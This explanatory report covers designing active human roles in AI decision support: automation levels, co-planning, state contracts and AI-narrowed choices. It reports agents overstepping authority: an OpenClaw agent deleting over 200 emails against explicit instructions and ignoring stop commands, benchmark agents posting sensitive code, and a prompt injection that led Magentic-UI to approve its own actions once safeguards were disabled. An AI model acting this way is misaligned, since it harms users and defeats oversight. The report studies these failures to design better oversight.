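# Designing active human roles in AI decision support, with reversible execution

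## The stages of an AI-supported decision and who does what in each

AI decision support is software that helps a person choose what to do. For example, a program might mark suspicious spots on a scan before a radiologist looks at it, or rank routes for a dispatcher. Much of this software now also carries out the choice. An AI system that acts through tools, such as by running commands, changing files or sending messages, is called an agent.

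Designers decide what the software shows, in what order, and where it stops to wait for a human, and these choices largely determine how much thinking the person does. In an active role, the person does part of the reasoning or choosing before a result is final. In a passive role, the person only monitors, or accepts or rejects a finished result. The two roles can look the same to an observer because someone clicks a button in both.

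The worry about passive human roles predates today's AI. It comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines and developed around cockpits and control rooms. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) argue that this research still applies. They say the opacity of current AI worsens familiar problems, such as people losing track of what a system is doing, without changing their basic structure.

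### Six stages, one refund

Take an invented case. A customer writes to an online shop that a coffee machine, bought 35 days ago for €240, leaks. The shop refunds faulty goods for 30 days and offers a repair after that, and staff may make exceptions. A clerk handles the request with an AI system that can read the order record and the shop's rules, write emails and issue payments. The decision has six stages:

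1. Stating intent: someone says what a good outcome would be and which limits hold. Here that might be treating the customer fairly and keeping to the 30-day rule unless the shop is at fault.
2. Presenting options: a refund, a replacement, a repair, a partial refund, a refusal.
3. Evaluating: someone compares the options with the facts of the case.
4. Deciding: someone picks one.
5. Executing: the money moves, or the email goes out.
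6. Learning: over the following weeks the shop finds out how the choice turned out, and someone (or nobody) changes a rule, the system's instructions or their own habits.

Real decisions are messier than this. A clerk who finds that no option fits will go back and ask again what the customer wants.

The order record lacks two facts. The customer phoned about the leak on day 12, but the phone log is in a different system. Two other buyers have reported leaks close to the electrical base of the same model this month.

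In the version with a passive clerk, a manager stated the intent months ago by instructing the AI system to apply the refund rules. The system generates and compares the options without showing them to the clerk, then displays one line (outside 30 days, offer repair), a drafted email and two buttons. The clerk has sixty more requests in the queue and approves. The email goes out, and the clerk never hears about the machine again. This is recommendation-centric support, in which the AI proposes a complete answer and the person accepts, edits or rejects it.

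An active clerk starts from a different screen. It shows the customer's message and prompts the clerk to enter what the customer wants and whether anything about the case is unusual. The clerk notices the words "I already called about this". The system then lists the options with the points for and against each, and notes that it can't access the phone log. The clerk finds the call from day 12 in the log and chooses a full refund. The system fills in the payment and the clerk checks the amount. Two weeks later, the clerk's screen shows that the machine came back with water in its base. The clerk asks the manager whether the shop should still be selling that model.

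The second version might take four minutes, compared with twenty seconds for the first. When the recommendation was already right, the shop gains little from the extra time.

### Where the stages come from

Engineers first used a single scale to describe the degrees to which people and computers share decisions. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do varied undersea work alone, so the practical solution was a human operator on the surface with some help from a computer. One system from the same MIT laboratory let an operator record a string of commands for unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, then run them all with one button. The operator could take back control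 by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop.

The scale has ten levels. In the version that became standard through Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the computer does roughly the following:

1. offers no help, so the person does everything
2. offers a full set of options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. suggests one
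5. carries out the suggestion if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts
7. acts, then always informs the person
8. acts, and informs the person on request
9. acts, and informs the person only when it determines that it should
10. decides and acts alone, ignoring the person

A rule that nothing takes effect until a person has chosen or approved it is satisfied up to level 5, but not at level 6, where the system acts unless the person objects. The person's role stops being active before that. At level 3 they still have to compare options and choose, at level 4 they may or may not do so, and at level 5 they mostly say yes or no. The passive clerk works at level 5, formally controlling every refund but taking hardly any part in the reasoning.

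The ten levels combine which job the computer does with how much of it the computer does. Endsley and Kaber (1999) separated the two in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, distinguishing four jobs: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people then worked on a simulated control task with these jobs divided in various ways, and the automation failed several times. People gained most from automatic implementing while everything worked, but they recovered worse from a failure when they had taken no part in the implementing.

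Two other results suggest that more human involvement is not always better. When a person and a computer generated options jointly, performance was worse than when either did it alone. When the computer selected an option, people had a lighter workload and better situation awareness (understanding of what is happening in the system they are responsible for), though performance barely improved.

A year later Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens settled on four stages that many researchers still use: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital system can produce a diagnosis with no human input and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor. The refund system could automate the record lookup and the payment, and leave the analysis and the decision to the clerk.

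These schemes match the six stages only roughly, partly because the older ones make a separate step of watching or gathering facts.

| Stage | Sheridan and Verplank | Endsley and Kaber | Parasuraman and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating intent | no place | no place | no place |
| Presenting options | levels 2 to 4 | generating | selecting, at its lower levels |
| Evaluating | hidden inside levels 3 and 4 | monitoring, part of selecting | acquiring and analysing |
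| Deciding | the last word passes to the computer after level 5 | selecting | selecting |
| Executing | the computer acts from level 5 up | implementing | implementing |
| Learning | only reports of what the computer did | monitoring, in part | no place |

Intent is missing because the operator of an undersea arm or a chemical plant usually started with a goal, such as bringing up an object or holding a temperature, so nobody needed a stage for working it out. But a customer who writes that a machine leaks may want money, a working machine or an apology. Schrills and Franke account for intent with a "reference function", the desired state against which a person or a machine compares the present one. The person's reference function consists of priorities and expectations for the situation, while the machine's consists of objectives from its training or design. They think the two need not be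 identical but should not contradict each other on key aims. They offer this as a framework for designers and leave testing it to later work.

Learning has no proper stage in the older schemes either, although the best-known argument against passive roles partly turns on it.

### Why passive roles fail

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at process plants and flight decks, where the usual plan was to automate normal running and have an operator step in when something went wrong. Designers who thought operators were unreliable automated whatever work they could, which left operators to watch the machine and take over from it when problems arose.

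Taking over is harder than running the plant by hand all along. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may make the process oscillate when first trying to steady it. Knowledge fades too, and Bainbridge held that people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Operators of manual plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no time to do this.

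Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge cited 1950 vigilance experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth for this finding. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log helps little, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. So the most reliable systems, where an operator rarely has to step in, may need the most spending on training.

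Bainbridge's argument about checking is the one that bears most directly on AI advice. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than an operator and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot verify the decisions as they come and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is a poor check on them.

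The vigilance limit applies only loosely to the refund clerk, because the clerk has to click on every request rather than watch a dial on which nothing happens. The loss of knowledge applies more closely, since a clerk who hasn't weighed up a refund for a year has little basis for judging a recommendation that looks odd.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Two years later, an engine lost power on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled and dived. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM that applies lessons from aviation to AI, reports that the aircraft fell 30,000 feet.

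Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion and discount contrary evidence. In an error of commission, people follow bad advice, as when the clerk offers a repair although the customer's message mentions an earlier call. In an error of omission, they miss something the system did not flag, as when nobody connects the three leaking machines. Early autopilot accidents involved both kinds of error. Overreliance is the broader term for accepting AI output that is wrong, and it can have more ordinary causes than bias, such as a long queue.

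An active human role is not good in itself. Bainbridge reported a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. The co-pilot article argues that the human should keep final control, but acknowledges that such oversight does not always improve results, since machines can be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. It bases its case for human control largely on accountability. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, in which a solution makes the problem bigger, to the standard remedies of human factors, including training and procedures.

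### Where performance dropped

Bainbridge based her argument mostly on industrial plants and aircraft. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments to test whether more automation leads to worse trouble when it fails. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant the machine did more within a stage or took on later stages. The team ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the rankings are exactly opposite) to +1 (they agree completely).

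More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), but with worse performance after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls.

Where the drop occurs matters more here than its average size, and in the six-stage sequence it starts between evaluating and deciding. Six of the experiments compared a system that only helped people understand the situation with one that also chose the action or helped choose it. Across those six, the correlations were much stronger, at +0.68 in normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. The team's explanation was that people keep their understanding of the situation up to date by choosing actions themselves. They advised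 keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever manual recovery is a serious concern, and they found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without the drop.

The −0.90 is uncertain because at most four of the six experiments measured recovery, and the method counted only whether an effect was statistically significant, not how large it was. The individual results also do not all agree, since Endsley and Kaber's experiment, one of the 18, found better situation awareness under automatic selecting.

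Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, raised the different objection that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They compared those four with their own simulator study of licensed nuclear plant operators and saw little sign of the trade-off. The degree of automation made no measurable difference to any outcome among air traffic controllers, and the nuclear operators' situation awareness rose with it. But only the controller study, of these five, tested recovery after a breakdown, so the lumberjack effect is still largely untested, rather than refuted, for skilled professionals.

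They also pointed out that several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the approach against similar doubts from David Kaber, co-author of the 1999 scheme, and argued that a revised trade-off model could answer some of them. The stages seem useful for describing who does what, but there is little evidence that they predict how well people will perform in complex work.

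The meta-analysis is better evidence about earlier automation than about current AI systems. All its experiments predate today's language models, and its recovery figures come from complete breakdowns, after which people knew they had to take over. When an AI system recommends the wrong refund, its answer is fluent and looks like all the others, so nothing alerts the clerk to take over.

### Support that turns into automation

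A shop that buys a tool to help its clerks evaluate options probably does not intend the tool to decide for them. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a decision they meant to support. The paper describes four arrangements along a spectrum, focusing mostly on the analysis and the choice.

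At the lowest level of automation, the person does all the analysis. The AI may still ask questions, as in the Reflection Machine, a design that prompts people to examine their own reasoning. At the second level, the AI supplies evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any, but the person usually has no part in producing that evidence. At the third, the AI analyses the case and selects an answer, and the person supervises. At the fourth, no person takes part in the individual decision.

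Most recommendation tools belong to the third arrangement, whatever their makers call them, because the person starts from the system's output and has to make sense of an answer that already exists. Holmberg and colleagues warn that such backward reasoning can introduce its own biases. Adding an explanation may not help, because studies they cite found that people let the explanation convince them. A common remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. That gets them thinking, but the two analyses stay separate, and the person now compares the AI's answer with a view they are already attached to. Process-oriented support is meant to avoid this separation by having the AI help with steps of the person's own reasoning instead of proposing the answer first.

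The approve button therefore tells us very little about the refund clerk's role. The shop can truthfully say that a human decides every case, but it has automated the evaluation. It probably never discussed this, because it adopted the tool to save time and the recommendation was the most convenient feature. Holmberg and colleagues suggest adding friction, which means deliberate points at which the software slows people down, prompts them with a question or hands back part of the analysis.

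The paper is a conceptual workshop paper with no experiment of its own, and its claims are modest. It acknowledges that low automation does not guarantee an engaged person, and that high automation may be the better design where stakes are low or time is short. A shop could reasonably automate all its refunds for €8 phone cases, for example.

### Two safeguards

Designers have two main safeguards against the errors that remain. The first is human final choice, the rule that nothing takes effect until a person has chosen or approved it, which applies just before executing. The second is reversibility, which matters afterwards and means how far someone can restore or make good the effects of an action, who can do so, and for how long. In the case of the leaking machine, human final choice failed because the clerk approved the wrong answer. Reversibility would have helped in part, since the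 shop can still pay the refund a month later, but by then the customer has spent the month with water near a live socket. Both safeguards depend on somebody noticing the mistake. The person making the final choice has perhaps twenty seconds to notice it. Reversibility may extend that to weeks, but the extra time doesn't help if nobody at the shop looks at refused refunds again.

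## Stating intent: agreeing on a plan and its limits before an agent acts

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that ran on Yue's own computer and took instructions by chat. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to", a rule that amounted to human final choice, but OpenClaw started deleting e-mails anyway. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that more than 200 were lost.

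The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue believes that the real inbox, which was much larger, triggered a process called compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. On that account, the instruction got lost roughly like this:

1. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. For an agent, that text includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned, which here meant the contents of e-mails.
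2. A large inbox fills up the space.
3. The software replaces the older text with a shorter summary so that work can continue. This is compaction.
4. Anything the summary leaves out is gone as far as the model is concerned. In this case it left out the rule about waiting.
5. The agent carries on with a messy inbox to sort, a tool that can delete, and no rule against using it.

The test inbox was probably too small to fill the space, in which case weeks of good behaviour there revealed nothing about this failure.

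The agent's later reply to Yue is weak evidence that it never lost the rule. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". But Yue's question itself contained the rule, and a model can easily claim to remember something it has just read.

Yue noticed the mistake while it was happening. Software blogger Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the agent running a command labelled "Nuclear option", which would trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on a keep list. From a phone, Yue typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". According to HackerNoon's *Your agent doesnt need to be malicious to ruin your day*, none of these messages worked, and she had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent to kill its processes.

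The accounts give no technical reason why the phone messages failed. They probably failed partly because the phone could only add text to the conversation. Such a message can stop the agent only if the program passes it to the model between two actions and the model responds by stopping, whereas killing the process requires neither step.

### Agreeing on a plan first

In co-planning, the person and the agent agree on a written plan before the agent acts, whereas Yue's agent started work as soon as it was given an instruction. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that uses co-planning. The user types a task, and the system asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in the chat, and nothing runs until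 the user accepts the plan.

Editing the plan lets people add what they know. For example, an agent asked for a laptop charger may plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only the manufacturer sells the official charger can change that plan.

Once the task is running, the user can pause it, take over the browser the agent is using, and hand it back. The agent can ask for help, for example with a CAPTCHA. If the plan has to change midway, the user must approve the new version.

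Consequential actions go through a separate check. Developers label each type of action as never, maybe or always irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the system does it without prompting the user. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system prompts the user. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a second language model evaluates the particular click to determine whether a prompt is needed.

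The team tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require browsing the web, reading files and writing code. The system answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

The simulated user was a language model with a human-written solution plan for each question, so it had far more information than most real users would. It also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the system had produced none. The total gain was 21.6 percentage points, so much of it may have come from those answers rather than from better planning. A different simulated user, with a stronger model but no solution plans, raised the score to 42.6%.

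Twelve real people also tried the system, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Seven of them edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. Three were disappointed that the system did not adopt their changes. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more within a step than its description covered, so an accepted plan limits an agent only loosely.

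### Plans that look right

Co-planning also assumes that people can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each worked through six everyday tasks with an assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment.

The experiment had four groups. One accepted the plan and its execution without changing either. A second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A third could not edit the plan but approved or corrected each action as the assistant carried it out. The fourth did both. Three tasks started with a flawed plan and three with a correct one.

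| Task | Starting plan | Judged the plan correctly | Right result: no involvement | Editing the plan | Checking actions | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | correct | 80–97% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
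| Flights | correct | 82–90% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 75–85% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

People trusted most plans, whether or not the plans deserved it, and being able to edit a plan did not make people better at judging it. He et al. attribute this to how plausible the plans looked, since even the flawed ones had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

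The currency task shows how a plan can look correct and still fail. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in a single step. The assistant turned each step into only one action, so it always missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule, and splitting the step would have fixed the problem. Among people who could not edit the plan, the outcome was never correct, yet 80 to 89% trusted the plan to produce a correct one.

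The credit card task is weaker evidence for the warning. The experiment counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, but this plan produced the right result 78% of the time without help, so most people who trusted it would have been right about the outcome.

Editing the plan corrected a few currency exchanges, but on the alarm task people made a perfect plan worse, and the results got worse too. Checking the actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Across all six tasks, the groups averaged 47 to 56% correct, with no reliable difference between them. People who took part in planning or execution felt less confident about that stage, and taking part increased their mental workload.

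The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of agents in late 2026. The finding about people is more likely to still hold, because newer models write even more convincing plans. But the experiment left out one benefit of planning together, because the researchers assigned the tasks and participants had no preferences of their own to add. Most of the editing in the Magentic-UI study was done to add such preferences.

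### Stating the result instead of the steps

A plan says what the agent will do, but usually not what it must leave alone. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, distinguish plan intent, which concerns the steps, from state intent, which concerns what must be true when the agent has finished. Their prototype, TaskVM, keeps three descriptions of a task: the desired state, the preserved state (facts that must not change) and the observed state, meaning what the applications currently show on screen. A task counts as done only if

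Valid ⇔ (observed ⊨ desired) ∧ (observed ⊨ preserved)

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∧ means "and".

Suppose someone wants an agent to move a project review from Tuesday at 14:00 to Wednesday at 14:00. The plan might be to open the calendar, move the review and message the attendees. The agent finds a one-to-one meeting already in the Wednesday slot, so it moves that meeting to 16:00. Every step of the plan has succeeded, but a colleague now has a meeting at a time they never agreed to.

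As a state contract, the same request looks like this:

- **Desired:** the review is on Wednesday at 14:00, and the attendees have a message with the new time.
- **Preserved:** the review's room and notes, and the times of all other meetings.
- **Observed:** whatever the calendar and the messages show afterwards.

Under this contract, the task fails if the agent moves the one-to-one, even if the agent reports success. But the agent could satisfy the contract by booking the review on top of the one-to-one, because the contract doesn't state that the two must not overlap. Users who state the results they want don't have to check the steps, but they still have to think of everything that matters.

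TaskVM uses a separate model, which cannot see the agent's reasoning, to check fresh screenshots against the contract. This model also looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so that a value that was already correct does not count as work done. It can check only what is visible on a screen, and it detects damage to a protected record but does not prevent it.

TaskVM met every applicable condition in 21 of 36 test tasks. An ordinary agent on the same model did so in 18, and an agent that wrote a plan first did so in 17. A lead of three or four tasks could easily be chance, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the ordinary agent. The planning agent sometimes failed by altering neighbouring form fields when it revised its plan.

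Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise recorded agent runs, once through TaskVM and once through a chat window. With TaskVM, people rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7, against 4.63 with the chat, and their trust at 5.54 against 4.36. But the same number of interventions, 12 of 35, passed at the first check under each interface. The study used replays to isolate people's impressions, so it could not show whether TaskVM gives better control of a live agent. Higher trust without better corrections is a reason for caution, because people in the plan-then-execute experiment readily trusted bad plans.

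### How often agents overstep

Yue's inbox is a single case. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents exceed the authority a user has given them. They collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 test tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for finishing it, and a list of actions that count as exceeding the user's authority.

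In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile, and allows it to consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but first it exceeds its authority by using the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The test environment deliberately leaves such actions possible. A simulated user answers questions and refuses proposals that go too far, but never states the limits unprompted. The team ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and inside three agent programs, making 6,864 runs in total. Another model judged the runs, and its judgements about overstepping matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

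Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and program to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%). Combinations that finished more tasks did not stay within their authority more often. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures in the instructions or surroundings led agents to exceed their authority more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%).

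Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. This overstates what their 19.2% figure can show, because every task derives from a situation in which an agent had already overstepped, and ordinary errands are presumably safer. The benchmark can also understate the risk, because it counts only actions listed in advance and its runs, limited to five minutes, do not resemble a long session with a full inbox. The figure is more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will overstep in everyday use.

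Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since whatever prompts an agent to ask may also make it more careful in other ways.

More questions from agents would annoy some users, but perhaps fewer than designers fear. Of the user reports analyzed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 4.2% concerned agents that took consequential steps without asking and 1.2% concerned agents that asked needlessly. The true gap may be smaller, because people who lose files are probably more likely to complain than people who click an extra button.

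### Limits in words and limits in software

Clear wording helps. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three models applied explicit written rules about when to act and when to ask, with a balanced accuracy of 97.3 to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. But judging one action with the rule in view is easier than following it throughout a long job, and *DelegationBench* warns that tests of judgement may overstate how carefully agents behave. Yue's rule was very explicit, but if the compaction account is right, it failed because it was no longer in the model's context.

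A limit the software enforces still works when the model has lost the instruction. If Yue had given OpenClaw permission to read mail but not to move or delete it, every deletion command would have returned an error, even after compaction.

Software can enforce a stop in the same way. TaskVM numbers each version of a task. When the user pauses the task and changes the goal, the number goes up, and the program discards any action the agent proposed under the old number. This doesn't depend on the model following the user's instruction, but it cannot undo an action already sent. TaskVM passed the pause-and-stop check in all 36 benchmark tasks.

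The agent must not be able to lift the limit itself. Mozannar and colleagues ran 24 attack scenarios against Magentic-UI, and none succeeded with the normal safeguards on. After the team disabled the safeguards in the code, malicious text on a web page could get the agent to log into its own control interface and approve its own actions.

Enforced limits are also coarse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which are overreach. Spending, sending and deleting each include some actions that the day's goals require and some that go beyond them, so a rule that either blocks or allows all deletion would not separate the two.

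With a read-only connection, Yue would have had to either delete the approved messages by hand or give the agent permission to delete after she read its suggestions. If she gave that permission, her instructions would again have been the only thing limiting the agent to the approved messages, unless the software blocked it from deleting anything not on the approved list.

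## Presenting options: a wildfire game in which AI narrows the choices

A read-only connection would have taken options away from Yue's agent, and a designer can also take them away from the person. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a system that does this in an online game about fighting a forest fire.

The game's map has 100 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. At each step the player clicks one burning tile to put it out, which leaves it burnt, and then the fire may spread. Healthy tiles show between one and nine trees. A tile with three trees has a 30% chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour, and a tile with nine trees has a 90% chance. Burning tiles go out by themselves after three steps. Once nothing is burning, the player's score is the number of healthy tiles left.

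The player can put out only one tile per step, so the hard part is working out which fire will do the most damage. For each burning tile, an AI trained on 150,000 simulated games estimates how the rest of the game would go if the player put that tile out next. The system fades out the tiles with poor estimated outcomes, and the player must click on one of the others. The player's role is active because they usually still have to compare several tiles, whereas recommendation-centric support would have shown them a single tile to accept or reject.

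### How the system builds the list

Straitouri and colleagues call the tiles that remain an action set. The system builds a new one at each step:

1. It scales the AI's estimates so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0.
2. It adds a small random boost, W, to every score except the best.
3. It keeps the best tile, plus every other tile whose boosted score is within a distance ε (epsilon) of the best.

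In symbols, a tile stays on the list if

scaled score + W ≥ best scaled score − ε

Suppose five tiles are burning and W is zero. These invented estimates show how many more tiles the player should expect to lose after putting out each burning tile.

| Tile | Expected further losses | Scaled score | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 1.00 | kept | kept |
| B | 21 | 0.95 | kept | kept |
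| C | 23 | 0.85 | removed | kept |
| D | 28 | 0.60 | removed | kept |
| E | 40 | 0.00 | removed | removed |

At ε = 1 the player can choose any of the five tiles, as if playing without help. At ε = 0 the AI has made the decision, because only tile A remains, though the random boost may occasionally keep a tile that nearly ties with A. Straitouri and colleagues therefore treat ε as a measure of human agency. It measures only how much freedom the list leaves, and a player with four tiles to choose from may still click without thinking.

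The same ε can also produce lists of very different lengths. The system appears to rescale the estimates at each step, so adding one terrible option can put a mediocre one back on the list. If a sixth tile had expected losses of 80, tile C would score 0.95 instead of 0.85 and return to the list at ε = 0.1, although its own expected losses had not changed.

### Searching for the best ε

If ε is too low, the player can't correct the AI's mistakes, and if it is too high, the list no longer protects players from their own. The team looks for the best value with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, like a gambler trying out slot machines. Each try is a whole game, played by a person at one value of ε. The search goes like this:

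1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play several games at the midpoint of each (0.25 and 0.75).
2. Drop any interval whose average result is too far behind the best one.
3. Halve the intervals that are left, play more games at each new midpoint, and repeat until the budget of games runs out.

A midpoint can represent nearby values of ε only if results change gradually with ε. The random boost ensures that they do. For example, the chance that tile B in the table is on the list rises smoothly as ε approaches 0.05, whereas B would join abruptly at that value if there were no boost.

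The evidence for the method comes from the test, where the search found the best ε and, for the same number of games, got closer than a simpler method that spread its tries evenly over 100 values. The paper also proves that the search probably ends close to the best value, but at the settings chosen for the test, the proof's upper limit on the chance of failure is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

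A full run of the search had a budget of 30,000 games, more than the participants played, so the team drew results from the recorded games. At the study's cost of about 33p a game, 30,000 new games would cost roughly £9,900, which is affordable. But a fire service cannot fight thousands of real fires to tune a setting. It would have to use a simulator, and the value it found would depend on how closely the simulated firefighters resembled real ones. The best value would probably also change whenever someone retrained the AI or the staff became more skilled.

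### What the players achieved

The team recruited 1,600 people online, who each played 10 games at various values of ε, for a total of 16,000 games. The top tenth of players earned double pay. Players did best when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12, which removes every tile that scores clearly below the AI's top-scoring tile. In that range, their average reward was 29.65% higher than for people playing unaided and 2.31% higher than for the AI playing alone. Several values of ε produced complementarity, where the person and the AI did better together than either did alone.

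These percentages compare tiles lost, not tiles saved, because the reward is roughly the score minus 100. Players with support lost about 30% fewer tiles than players without it. If unaided players lost 50 tiles on average, for example, the AI alone would lose about 36 and the supported players about 35.

So the AI alone would have achieved about 94% of the improvement. The remaining gain is at most 2.3 tiles on a 100-tile map. It is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the team seems to have picked the best values of ε from the same games it used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate a small difference. Anyone who cared only about the score in this game would have little reason to pay a player.

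The gain could be larger outside the game. The AI and the players saw the same map, but a fire officer may know things that no sensor records, such as which crew is exhausted. Straitouri and colleagues cite such knowledge as a reason to want complementarity. This knowledge also makes the faded tiles more of a problem, because the AI may remove an option whose advantages only the officer can see.

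Players could improve on a much stronger AI because the two make different mistakes. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyses this mathematically. In its main model, an algorithm ranks some options and shows its top few to a person, who picks the one they rank highest. Both rankings contain random errors. Suppose there are three options, and the person and the algorithm would each pick the best one 57% of the time on their own. If the algorithm drops its last choice and the person picks from the other two, the success rate in the model is 60%. The algorithm sometimes drops the best option, but more often it drops a worse one that the person would have chosen.

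The benefit depends on the person judging independently. Donahue and colleagues found that when the algorithm's order influenced the person's own ranking, the pair did worse than either would alone. The wildfire display shows no order, since the available tiles stay in their places on the map and none is marked as best. A list of treatments or job candidates ranked by the AI might remove the benefit.

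### Why players need not judge when to trust the AI

With ordinary AI advice, people see a suggestion and decide whether to follow it. They benefit only if they can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong, which many studies have found difficult. With a forced shortlist, the player doesn't have to judge whether the AI is right about a particular fire and only has to choose the best of the available tiles. The designer has already decided how far to rely on the AI by choosing the ε that gave the best results on average.

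The average result should also be no worse than that of the person or the AI alone, because the search includes ε = 1 and ε = 0. This holds only if the search finds the right value and conditions stay the same afterwards.

The idea comes from earlier work by the same group on prediction sets, which are short lists of possible labels for something like an image. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed that experts should have to pick from such a list. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding how long the list must be:

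1. Take a classifier, a program that gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1.
2. Run it on a set of examples whose correct labels are known, and note the score it gives to each correct label.
3. Find the cutoff that the correct label reaches in, say, 95% of these examples.
4. For a new image, list every label that reaches the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.07 and the classifier scores an image as dog 0.55, cat 0.30, bear 0.09 and every other label below 0.07, the list is dog, cat and bear. Over many images, about 95% of the lists will contain the right label if the new images resemble the old ones. A higher target makes the lists longer and the choice harder, so the target controls the number of options, as ε does in the wildfire game.

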